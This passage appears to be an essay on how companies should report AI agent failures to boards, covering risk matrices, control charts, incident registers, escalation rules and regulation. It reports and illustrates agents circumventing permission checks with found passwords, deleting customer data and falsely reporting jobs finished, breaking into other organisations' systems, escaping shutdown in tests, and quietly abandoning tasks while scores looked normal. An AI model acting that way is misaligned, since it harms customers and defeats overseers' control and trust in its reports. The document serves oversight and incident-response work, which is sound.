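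Companies' risk matrices often fail to meet even Cox's easier conditions. A review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones. Many practitioners also took the ranges for their rows and columns from company documents, since there is no scientific method for choosing them.

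Matrices remain in use despite these problems because they are easy to use and people find them intuitive. Wall (2011), in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices*, adds that people often defend them as the only approach available. That defence is reasonable when a team has only rough opinions and needs a way to start discussing them, but weak when the team has a frequency and a cost that it can multiply. If the figures are uncertain, staff can draw each risk as a rectangle covering its plausible range, as in the graphical method that Kutej, Rass and Alexandrowicz tried with healthcare professionals in *Comparing Traditional and Graphical Risk Matrices*. If the rectangle covers three colours, readers can at least see that the correct colour is unknown.

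### Labels matter more than the matrix

Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested whether matrices help people compare risks. In their first experiment, 1,426 people in the UK saw flood risks in one of three kinds of matrix or in a short paragraph. They then answered 18 questions, such as which of two risks a council had reduced more.

The questions were hard because each level on the likelihood scale was five times the one before, so moving a risk from the fourth level to the third cuts its likelihood much more than moving another from the second to the first. People who saw a standard matrix averaged 7.6 correct answers and those who read the text averaged 7.2, a difference that could easily be chance. Only a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the dangerous corner did significantly better than the text, and people who saw it averaged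 just 7.75.

In a second experiment with 1,273 people, some participants saw the five levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The average number of correct answers was 7.6 with the first labels and 10.4 with the second. Some questions asked how many times larger one risk was than another, which people could read directly from the second set of labels, but the improvement was still clear without those questions.

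The format made much less difference. Text with the new labels and a separate key scored 10.9, as good as nearly any matrix. The Winton Centre leaflet reports about 11 correct answers out of 18 for its recommended design, which combines the new labels with growing cells. In the experiment, a matrix with the same labels and ordinary cells scored almost the same.

The participants were members of the public who looked at one or two risks at a time, and most had not used a matrix before. A risk committee with 30 risks on a page might get more out of a matrix. The experiments also did not test colour. Even with the best format, people got about seven of 18 answers wrong, which is a reason to doubt that directors can compare risks reliably at a glance.

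The usual severity labels have the same fault. If a board has agreed that an S4 failure is 1,000 times as bad as an S1 failure, the labels S1 to S4 make the gap look much smaller. Staff could print the agreed weights of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 beside them. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers can make a rough judgment look precise, so staff should also note on the page that the weights are judgments, not measurements. New readers may dislike the change at first, since 42% of participants preferred the familiar labels and 35% the more useful ones.

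### Telling a change from chance

A traffic-light status does not show whether the latest figure differs from earlier ones by more than chance would explain, but readers tend to assume it does.

In the two-month example, the S3 indicator is green up to 120 failures and amber up to 200. Suppose the agents aren't changing and S3 failures average 115 a month. Random variation will push the count above 120 in about 30% of months. If a manager demands an explanation each time, staff will find one and fix something. The next month will probably be green, because 70% of months are, so the fix will appear to have worked.

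A control chart is designed to prevent this. It shows the figures over time with a line at their average and control limits on either side, usually two or three standard deviations away (a standard deviation is a measure of how much figures typically vary). For independent events, the standard deviation of a monthly count is roughly the square root of its average:

control limits = average ± 3 × √average

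With an average of 115, the limits are 83 and 147. Counts between them are probably normal variation. Anyone who wants fewer S3 failures should look at what all the failures have in common instead of asking what went wrong in June.

The chart can also show a change that the colour does not. If S3 failures had averaged 60 a month, the limits would be 37 and 83. A jump to 110 would be far outside them, and the indicator would still be green.

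Directors rarely see charts like this, at least in English hospitals. *Considering Chance in Quality and Safety Performance Measures* (Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues, 2017) examined one set of board papers from each of 30 randomly chosen hospital trusts. The median set was 148 pages long. The 30 sets contained 1,488 charts, of which 589 concerned quality and safety. Only 88 of those 589 indicated the role of chance in any way, and 13 of the 30 boards received no such chart.

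The paper's abstract gives the share as 6% (88 of all 1,488 charts), but the team checked only the quality and safety charts for this, so 15% is the fairer figure. Board committees may also have received better charts than the full board did. But even most of the good charts were incomplete, since only six of the 72 control charts stated where the limits were.

In one of the hospital charts, the readmission rate peaked in December, which might well have led a director to call for an investigation. When the researchers redrew the chart with control limits, the peak was within the range expected by chance, and an unusually low figure in May stood out more.

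Where to put the limits depends partly on values. Month B had 140 S3 failures, against an average of 115. That count is inside limits set at three standard deviations but outside limits set at two (94 and 136). Chance would produce a count that high in about 1% of months. Schmidtke and colleagues argue that the choice should reflect the consequences of investigating and of not investigating, and that statistics cannot settle it. That is a reason to use the tighter limits for serious failures and accept a few more false alarms.

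The square-root formula also gives limits that are too narrow if failures come in clusters. Schmidtke and colleagues recommend a different chart as the default, the XmR chart, which takes its limits from how much the figures have actually moved:

control limits = average ± 2.66 × average change from one month to the next

Neither version shows whether the average is acceptable. A company with 300 S3 failures every month would have a stable chart. Decision makers need the chart to show the threshold for what the company will tolerate alongside the control limits, which reflect only its past results.

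### Charts for rare events

Monthly control charts stop working when events are rare. If S4 failures average one a month, the upper limit is 1 + 3 × √1, or four, so three failures in one month would not count as a signal. The lower limit is below zero, so even a month with no failures would not count as an improvement.

A smaller company would learn even less from its monthly chart. At the same rate per session, the company with 2 million sessions a month would have an S4 failure about every ten months, so its chart would show mostly zeros and an occasional 1.

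Staff can instead plot the gap between one failure and the next, measured in days or, better, in monitored sessions. Each failure adds a point as soon as it happens. If failures occur at random and the average gap is *m* sessions, the chance of a gap no longer than *t* is:

P(gap ≤ *t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

For the larger developer, *m* is 20 million sessions, or one month. About 5% of gaps would be shorter than 1 million sessions (a day and a half), and another 5% would be longer than 60 million (three months). So, as in the rule of three, going three times the usual gap without a failure is reasonable evidence that the rate has fallen.

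One short gap between failures is weak evidence that the failure rate has risen. To keep false alarms to 1%, the developer would have to ignore any gap longer than about 200,000 sessions, and a sixfold rise in the failure rate would then set off the alarm after only 6% of gaps. Adding several gaps together works much better. Five consecutive gaps will total less than 26 million sessions only 1% of the time if the rate has not changed, but 88% of the time if it has risen sixfold. In month B, six failures occurred within 20 million sessions, so the five gaps between them would have set off this alarm before the month was over.

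The gaps should exclude sessions that nobody monitored, or they will lengthen whenever monitoring is cut.

### Why every severe failure needs an investigation anyway

A manager who has learned to use control charts could draw the dangerous conclusion that a severe failure can be ignored if it happens every month. The charts are meant to stop people reacting to single points within the limits, and one S4 failure a month is within the limits. Hardly anyone would say that a company should ignore an agent breaking into another organisation's systems just because it happens every month.

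The two pieces of advice are compatible because they concern different decisions. A control chart helps a manager decide whether the failure rate has changed, while an investigation is meant to find out how one failure happened and whether the same conditions still exist. The password session in the invented company would not have changed any trend, but anyone who read the transcript would have learned that agents could find passwords in configuration files.

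The chart also calculates its average from past data, so past problems become part of the baseline. If a company has had one S4 failure a month for two years, one a month counts as normal on the chart, much as NASA came to treat damaged seals as normal. A new company has no past data. Schmidtke and colleagues cite recommendations of 10 to 35 data points for setting control limits. At one S4 failure every ten months, it would take more than eight years to collect ten gaps between failures and 29 years to collect 35.

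An investigation that takes $20,000 of staff time is worth doing if it has more than a 2% chance of preventing another S4 failure that would do $1 million of damage. It would almost never be worthwhile for an S1 failure that costs $10, so staff should rely on the chart for those.

The control chart does help prevent one kind of overreaction. While S4 failures stay within the limits, the head of the agent platform should not announce that safety has collapsed after one failure, or take credit for a recovery after a month without any. The statistician W. Edwards Deming warned that adjusting a stable process after every result makes its results more variable. A company that adds a restriction after each failure and relaxes it after each month without one would be doing roughly that. A better response to a failure within the limits is to fix the specific weakness and then check what the failure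 has in common with earlier ones, since a stable rate suggests that they may share a source.

### Coloured zones in AI risk reports

Some AI evaluators also report their results in colours. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses two thresholds for each area of risk. A yellow line is an early warning, and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. They create three zones:

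| Zone | Response |
|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both |

All the recent models that the laboratory tested in 2025 were in the green or yellow zones, but the results varied by area, according to a summary of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks, while most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

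Unlike many dashboards, these zones pair each colour with a response and give each area its own rating, so a good result on cyberattacks cannot offset a bad one on persuasion. But none of the three colours means "could not rule out". Staff would have to mark such a model green, which would overstate its safety, or yellow, which would make it look the same as a model that definitely crossed the line. A separate marking for "unknown" would solve this, preferably a dark or striped one so that nobody mistakes it for safe.

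Version 1.5 of the report, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), updates five of the seven areas. Its abstract, conclusions and change log give results by experiment and do not mention zones, although the conclusions describe current risks as manageable. One experiment shows how much a colour rating would leave out.

The team gave AI agents the job of keeping an online service running while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it. An agent could add copies to the service, which the process would then shut down too, or it could escape by setting up a separate service. The test covered 21 versions of models, mostly from 2024 and 2025:

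| Model | Made new copies | Escaped | Used excessive resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude was the best at escaping. Gemini seldom escaped but used the most excess resources of any model, and Liu and colleagues considered its behaviour the most alarming. Rating both yellow would hide that they need different safeguards. A green rating for Llama, which never escaped, would hide how uncertain its result is. Every percentage in the results is a multiple of ten, so each model probably had only ten runs. By the formula behind the rule of three, no escapes in ten runs is consistent with a true rate as high as 26%.

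The right colour also depends on how a company releases a model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, apply the red and yellow lines from a newer version of the Shanghai framework to models that anyone can download. They argue that developers should set more cautious triggers for these models, because a company can't monitor or withdraw a model after people have downloaded it. A score that is green for a model available only through a company's own service could therefore be yellow for a downloadable one. A reader who sees only "green" can't tell which kind of release the evaluators had in mind.

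### When colour is worth using

Colour is useful because readers take it in quickly and find it hard to ignore. A director with 20 lines to read and ten minutes before the meeting will probably look at the red ones first, which is usually the right place to start. Proto and colleagues suggest removing colour when the aim is to inform people without bias, but they think it might help when the aim is to persuade people to act, for example by marking the level at which they should reduce a risk.

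A safety dashboard has to show when someone must act and also help people judge risks. Colour suits an indicator when crossing the threshold changes what someone must do, as it does when a nuclear reactor gets a red finding. Colour is a poor guide to how large a risk is, whether it is growing or which of two fixes is better, because none of these changes suddenly at the threshold.

To answer those questions, readers need the number, the threshold and a chart with control limits beside the colour. When the developer's managers choose between the two fixes, the proposal should leave out the colours and say that one fix would prevent one severe failure a month and the other would prevent six.

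## Writing a report that keeps severe failures visible

The board in the two-month example saw a 14% fall in the failure rate and a green status. Staff could have used the same records to write a page that opened with the six S4 failures. The failure details below are invented, like the rest of the example.

| | Original page | Rewritten page |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Green, improving | Red: six S4 failures, cause not confirmed, owner is the head of the agent platform |
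| Severe events | None listed | All six, one by one |
| Counts | Total failure rate 0.0947%, down 14% | S4: 6 (last month 1). S3: 140 (100). S2: 1,800 (2,000). S1: 17,000 (20,000) |
| Exposure | Not given | 20 million sessions in each month |
| Looked for but not seen | Not given | No agent exposed customers' data, but the underlying rate could be as high as 3 cases a month |
| Coverage | Not given | The monitor read every session and caught all 60 failures that staff planted, so it probably misses fewer than 5%. Nobody checked for harm spread over several sessions, or checked test runs by outside vendors |
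| Dissent | Not given | The head of the agent platform would keep the update of the 1st, because six failures against one could be chance and smaller failures fell by 3,200 |
| Decision | None asked for | Withdraw the update (the chief risk officer's advice), keep it but make agents stop when a permission check blocks them, or change nothing |

The list of severe events looks like this:

| Day | What the agent did | Harm | Had a check just blocked it? |
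|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Entered a supplier's server with a password from an old email | No data taken | Yes |
| 9 | Overwrote a customer's only backup | Half the files lost | No |
| 11 | Deleted a customer's order records and their backup | Six years of records lost | Yes |
| 17 | Guessed a password to another company's file store | Company still checking | Yes |
| 22 | Deleted a research group's survey data | All data lost | Yes |
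| 28 | Changed a setting on a supplier's server | Website down for three hours | Yes |

One paragraph then describes the worst case:

> On the 11th, a customer asked an agent to free some disk space. A permission check stopped the agent from deleting a folder. The agent then found an administrator's password in an old script, logged in, deleted the folder and its backup, and reported the job as finished. The customer noticed two days later, and staff could not restore the files. Agents can still read scripts like that one.

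A director could read all this in about two minutes. It is an illustration, and nobody has tested it on a board.

### Severe events and counts

The list comes first because it can show patterns that are lost in a count. Five of the six failures came just after a permission check had blocked the agent. If checks block agents in 2% of sessions, five failures occurred in 400,000 blocked sessions and one in the other 19.6 million. That would make an agent about 245 times as likely to do severe harm after a block, which gives the board a specific problem to fix.

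Someone has to investigate and write up each event, which is feasible for six failures but not for all 18,946. At 40 lines a page, the full list would run to about 470 pages. Real companies have the same problem, since Mills reported tens of thousands of incidents. The list therefore needs a cut-off, and S4 is the natural one here. The S3 failures would add about four pages, which staff could keep for directors who ask.

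Six vivid stories could also distract directors from the 17,000 minor failures. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much each type of failure costs. If an S1 failure costs $10 and an S4 failure $1 million, the S1 failures cost $170,000 in total and the S4 failures $6 million, so the S4 failures deserve most of the attention. If an S4 failure cost less than about $28,000, the S1 failures would do more damage. Printing the counts for all four levels lets directors make this comparison, but staff have to rate every failure, and directors will see small counts vary by chance.

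### Upper bounds and coverage

Readers can easily take "none seen" to mean "cannot happen", and printing the upper bound of three cases a month corrects that. But some directors will mistake an upper bound for a forecast, and a page with 30 such lines would look alarming even if the system were very safe. Staff should therefore print bounds only for the severe outcomes that the company has already said it most wants to prevent.

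A bound also has to be low enough to help with the decision. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined a survey of 16 Anthropic employees, which was the company's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. METR pointed out that the answers were consistent with anything from 0% to 50%, and suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

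The coverage line gives directors a chance to ask about gaps. For example, Anthropic's contractor chats ran unfiltered and unlogged from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic published a Risk Report in the middle of that period, but its staff had not included the contractor system in the assessment, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later August report. A line such as "not assessed: contractor systems" might have led someone to check.

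The commentary also describes an experiment in which several Claude agents shared a notebook while an automated program scored their work. One agent had doubts about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and said so in the notebook. Other agents followed. The scores looked normal, and researchers found out only after three days, when someone thought progress was slow and read the notebook. An honest coverage line would have listed all the scores as checked and the notebook as unread.

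However, staff can list only the gaps they know about, and people will soon stop reading a list that is the same every month. It is better to print only gaps that could hide an S4 failure, with new ones first.

### "1 in 20" or "5 in 100"

Six failures in 20 million sessions is the same rate as one in 3.3 million, but people may react differently to the two. In a series of online experiments, Pighin, Bogani and colleagues, in *The effect of the 1-in-X numerical format on choices*, gave 1,039 British participants £1 each. Participants could give up a few pence for certain or take a 5% chance of losing the whole pound, written as either "1 in 20" or "5 in 100". In the pooled results of all eight experiments, about 53% took the gamble when they read "1 in 20", compared with about 66% when they read "5 in 100".

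This evidence is fairly weak. The difference in choices was statistically significant in four of the eight experiments, and never by a wide margin. It disappeared when the certain loss rose to 7 pence, which made the gamble clearly the better bet. When participants also saw a picture of the winning and losing tickets, the wording no longer affected how likely they thought a loss was, but it still affected choices in one of the two experiments with the picture.

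Researchers have also found the opposite bias. People who want to draw a red jelly bean tend to prefer a tray with 30 red beans in 100 to one with 3 in 10, although the chances are equal. Pighin and colleagues write that researchers do not yet know when each bias is stronger. Their own study tested only a 5% risk, so nobody can infer from its results how a director would react to "1 in 3.3 million".

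A monthly page is probably safest if it keeps the same denominator, as in "6 in 20 million, up from 1 in 20 million". If the numerator stays at 1 instead, the figure changes from "1 in 20 million" to "1 in 3.3 million", and a hurried reader could mistake the smaller number for a smaller risk. Staff should also fix the format in advance, so that nobody can switch to whichever one produces the reaction they want.

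### The worst case, and whether experience would work better

A short narrative shows how an ordinary request led to severe harm and whether it could happen again. It should start before the harm. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident first explains how the test environments worked, including that agents had access to an internal service for installing software packages. A narrative that began with the break-in would have left out the conditions that staff could change.

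A single story can carry too much weight with readers. Pighin and colleagues cite research suggesting that one victim can have a stronger emotional effect than several. Staff should therefore choose the case by a fixed rule, such as highest severity and then highest cost, rather than by how well it reads. They should also avoid dramatic adjectives.

Some researchers have let people experience a simulated risk instead of reading about it. In earlier experiments, people who watched simulated stock returns judged the risk more accurately and invested more than people who read a description. Lejarraga, Ranganathan and Wulff tried to reproduce these results in four online studies with 3,804 participants (*Can simulated experience be harnessed to help people make investment decisions?*, 2024). Participants used one of several tools, or none, and then divided money between a safe deposit and a stock.

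One of the studies included a tail risk, a 2% chance in each round that the stock would lose about 70% of its value. Participants who watched simulated outcomes build up on a chart put 56% of their money in the stock. Those who read a description put in 47%, and those who got no help put in 53%. The researchers concluded that none of the tools made a marked difference. If anything, the description worked best, because in that study the deposit had a higher expected return than the stock.

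A simulation of ordinary use would be even less helpful for S4 failures. A director who read 1,000 random sessions from month B would see about one failure, probably an S1, and have a 0.03% chance of seeing an S4. The exercise could also do harm. Lejarraga and colleagues cite a study in which people were more likely to ignore a written warning after experiencing a run of safe outcomes. A board that has seen a year of green pages may react the same way.

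Neither team tested a format on a real board. Schmidtke and colleagues examined what hospital boards received, but not which formats led to better decisions. A company could run a small test by giving half its directors one version of an old monthly report and half the other, then asking them what they would do. With ten directors, though, the test could distinguish only a very large difference from chance.

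### Dissent and the decision

Readers can't tell from a recommendation alone how much the experts disagreed. Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that none of the 16 survey participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but five of them had first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted those five, but not the others, and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had, on reflection, become more pessimistic about the model's abilities.

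One of the five never directly answered the question. METR therefore proposed a more accurate summary: one participant gave no direct answer, and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, though it saw only summaries of the follow-ups. It agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on outside evidence because it considered the report's evidence inadequate. Including the dissent probably wouldn't have changed the conclusion, but readers of the report could not have known that.

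Naming the dissenter lets directors judge the person's expertise and ask questions. It may also keep junior staff quiet, so giving only a role, such as "a reviewer on the security team", is sometimes better. Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its scaling policy anonymously or by name, and the policy requires quarterly updates to the board on these reports, including any that prove unfounded. Directors should also know who could have blocked a dissenting view. For example, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not use it.

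The last line is a request for a decision, because otherwise a board can "note" six severe failures and move on. Whoever writes the options has a lot of influence over the outcome, so the options should always include "change nothing" and its expected consequences. If the board waits three months for its next meeting, it should expect about 18 more S4 failures at the current rate.

If the update caused all the changes between the two months, withdrawing it would bring back 3,000 S1 and 200 S2 failures a month and prevent 40 S3 and five S4 failures. The head of the agent platform and the chief risk officer may agree on these figures and still disagree about whether to withdraw the update, which is a good reason to put the decision before the board.

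### A register of severe events

A register has one entry for each event, and every entry has the same fields. The OECD, an international organisation, keeps a public register for AI. Its entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the event as an incident because real harm occurred, and lists safety and privacy as the principles involved. An AI system wrote the classification from a news article, so the entry depends on what journalists found out.

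Companies can record events that never reach the press. The six cases OpenAI disclosed in September included models hiding errors, misusing credentials and moving files online, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*. All six happened during training or testing.

Unlike a monthly dashboard, a register keeps an entry open until someone has dealt with the cause, and readers can compare events months apart. A register might have helped OpenAI connect its three warnings before the Hugging Face break-in. But it does not show exposure or coverage, so it works best as the source for the list at the top of the monthly page.

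### A written risk report

A written report can include reasons, conflicting evidence and changes since the last report. Anthropic's policy requires its Risk Reports to discuss noteworthy cases where the company departed from the safeguards it had described earlier. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" and included a chapter on failures in its own safety processes. The blogger thezvi, who had been sceptical of such reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the August report contained a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that Anthropic did not have to disclose.

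It was also 186 pages long. At two minutes a page, a director would need more than six hours to read it. Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February, was already over 100 pages long. Long reports are useful to reviewers and to staff who might spot an omission, but most directors will read only the summary, which can again leave out severe failures.

Written reports are also slow. Anthropic's reports only have to cover events up to a cutoff date, which can be 30 days before publication. Reports can be six months apart, so a severe failure the day after the cutoff might not appear in one for almost seven months. GovAI considers the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

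### A safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with each claim open to challenge. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. They concluded that the risk of a model's own actions contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. They published reviews by an internal team and by METR alongside the report. In a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, one of the report's Anthropic authors said METR could ask many parts of the company for information directly. METR disagreed with some details but accepted the conclusion.

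The August 2026 report set out its argument about misalignment more formally. It divided the risk into three kinds: misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left after safeguards

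The formula is true by definition, as thezvi points out, and nobody can yet measure its terms well. Its value lies in the claims that support each term. One is that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A director with only an hour should spend it examining that claim.

A single failure can also matter more in a safety case than in an average. Suppose the invented company claims in its safety case that permission checks stop agents from deleting customers' files. The failure on the 11th refutes that claim, even though it barely raises the failure rate. Thezvi uses a real event similarly. Part of Anthropic's argument is that its staff would notice serious misbehaviour in the logs, but they did not notice Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests until OpenAI's disclosure prompted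 a search.

Anthropic considered eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and argued that each was unlikely. Thezvi objects that this gives little protection against a way that Anthropic did not consider. More detail cannot fix this weakness in the format. The method also suits some risks better than others. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a 2026 blog post, notes that the August report treats automated research and chemical and biological weapons less formally than misalignment.

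Writing and reviewing a safety case takes months, so it suits a launch or the start of a large training run better than a monthly meeting. A company could produce the short page from the register every month, a written report two to four times a year, and a safety case before its largest decisions. If an S4 failure contradicts a claim in the safety case, the monthly page should identify the claim.

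### Legal exposure

Lawyers may object that a page like this creates evidence against the company, and the concern is realistic. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) used the company's own account of its cybersecurity incidents to argue that its systems might never have caught them. Fifteen US states have demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face break-in be preserved, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. In November, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control.

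Six failures left off the board's page are still in the logs. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also send the authorities a timeline, the chain of events and a root cause analysis after a serious incident, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). They must keep these documents for at least five years.

Unlike the logs, the rewritten page is proof that the directors knew. That proof could count heavily against them if they then do nothing. This is a drawback for the directors, but it also gives them a reason to act, which customers who could lose their records would presumably want them to have.

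Staff can reduce legal exposure without hiding anything. They can separate what they know from what they suspect, leave out speculation about blame, and record what the company did in response. Before the first S4 failure, they should also agree with the lawyers on how to handle the page, because rules made afterwards will look like concealment. Anthropic's policy lets it redact its public Risk Reports for reasons such as legal compliance, trade secrets, public safety and privacy, but requires it to disclose that each redaction exists. A similar rule would work for a board page. Lawyers could cut a sentence if they marked the cut, and any director could ask to read the original.

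## Escalating single events and testing that they arrive

Even the rewritten page for month B would reach the board too late to prevent most of the failures it lists. If staff finish the page ten days after the month ends, the failure on the 4th will be five weeks old when directors first read about it, and at least five more will have happened. A severe event therefore needs escalation, which means reporting it to more senior people separately from the regular report.

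A weekly report might also have been too slow for the Hugging Face break-in. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the open internet just after midnight on July 8, took the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers on July 11 and copied its source code on July 13. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI at 12:03 UTC on July 19. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. By 15:59, they had taken control of an underlying server.

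### What an escalation rule has to settle

The invented company with 2 million sessions a month might write this rule:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Any event with potential severity S4, any unauthorised action on another organisation's systems, or a second unexplained S3 event of the same kind within 90 days |
| Deadline | After a reviewer rates the event, the on-call responder decides within 30 minutes whether to stop the agents. The chief risk officer hears within four hours, and the chief executive and the chair of the board's safety committee within 24 hours |
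| Recipient | A named person and a deputy for each step, none of them from the team that runs the agents |
| Power to stop | The on-call responder can stop the agents without asking anyone. Only the chief risk officer can restart them, after reading what caused the event |
| Decision not to escalate | The responder records the reason and the evidence, and another team reads these entries every week |

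The trigger includes repeated S3 events because each of OpenAI's early warnings looked minor by itself. If OpenAI's on-call staff had logged their reason for letting the run continue on June 27, the responders who found a compromised service eight days later could have checked whether that reason still held. A busy team may fill such a log with stock phrases, so the second team should also reopen a few cases at random.

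OpenAI has announced a rule with several of these parts. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as a violation of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause it if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, by contrast, the run continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

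Some of this was still a plan when OpenAI published it in August. The company was developing severity-based triggers for behaviour such as unauthorised coordination between agents, and software that would stop a test if nobody answered a page. It still had to clarify who may pause or restart work.

OpenAI has separate targets for telling the public. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a suspected case of misalignment, and can go to senior leadership if they disagree with a decision not to disclose it. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving other organisations generally take longer, and these will often include the worst incidents. The firmest deadlines therefore apply to the milder cases, although OpenAI may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating.

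A deadline that starts at detection can leave out most of the delay. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic didn't detect it until late September, and the police heard in early October. Staff should record when each event happened, when someone noticed it and when each recipient heard.

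### The federal practices of October 2026

Three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) have since published voluntary advice for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The document defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or security measures set by their operator. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an event that only created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

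The password session was a near miss if judged by harm, but it would probably be a full control incident under the federal definition, because the agent switched off a safeguard. A company that used this definition could escalate the session without first agreeing on how likely an intruder was.

The federal agencies ask developers to set severity scores, build ways to stop agents quickly, rehearse their response and verify that they have contained the agents before restarting them. But the agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now each company has to write its own scale. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), the guidance also calls for executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after learning the risks.

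### False alarms and alarm fatigue

People who receive many false alarms start to dismiss the real ones, which is known as alarm fatigue, so it matters how an incident is defined. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, proposes that developers notify the government within 24 hours of discovering an incident that threatens national security. It compares defining an incident to a company deciding what counts as a cyberattack. If the definition is too narrow, the company misses attacks. If it is too wide, the security team does unnecessary work, and if it is too complicated, attackers have more time while staff work out whether it applies.

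The invented company had 600 flags in March, and only the password session had potential severity S4. If every flag went to the chief risk officer, 599 of the messages would be unnecessary. If reviewers read the flags first, recognised 90% of S4 events and mistakenly rated 1% of the other sessions S4, the chief risk officer would get about seven S4 messages a month, of which about 13% would concern real S4 events.

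Whether a 13% chance justifies stopping the agents depends on the costs. If a pause costs $50,000 and prevents $1 million of damage when the alarm is real, it is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 5%. An unreviewed flag has only about a 0.2% chance of being real, so the same pause would usually waste money. OpenAI's rule requires a pause even when a real problem is unlikely, if staff cannot rule it out. That makes sense if the possible harm is very large, but staff will find the rule hard to follow if false alarms wake them every night.

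Reviewers in this example also miss one in ten real events, and they may miss more under pressure. At Anthropic, overloaded reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives. A company should therefore track what share of alarms are false and how long people take to respond to alarms. If responses are getting slower, fixing the monitor that produces the most false alarms will probably help more than telling staff to be vigilant.

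AI systems already do much of the screening and can do more. According to Johnson, METR's president told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. The October guidance cautions against relying on AI monitors alone.

### What governments require

If a company's own escalation fails, a legal duty to report could still bring a severe event to someone who can act on it. But many events do not trigger such a duty. In the United States, a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it unless there is a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a rule for its particular industry, according to Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

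A company's internal trigger for escalating incidents has to be lower than the legal threshold for reporting them. California requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess risks such as losing control of their technology, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law also requires companies to report some incidents, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that state officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold. A company that escalated only what California required it to report could therefore have left its executives unaware of a break-in at another company.

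OpenAI did notify the EU authorities about the break-in. GovAI points out that the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn. It recommends that governments extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of events that are serious enough, rules on what data developers must keep, and trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly.

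Rules for large developers also leave out people who run models on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to a new regulation in New York State by calling for independent incident reporting that covers open models and agents too. It cites a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. The developer of such a model might see no sign of the worm on its own dashboard.

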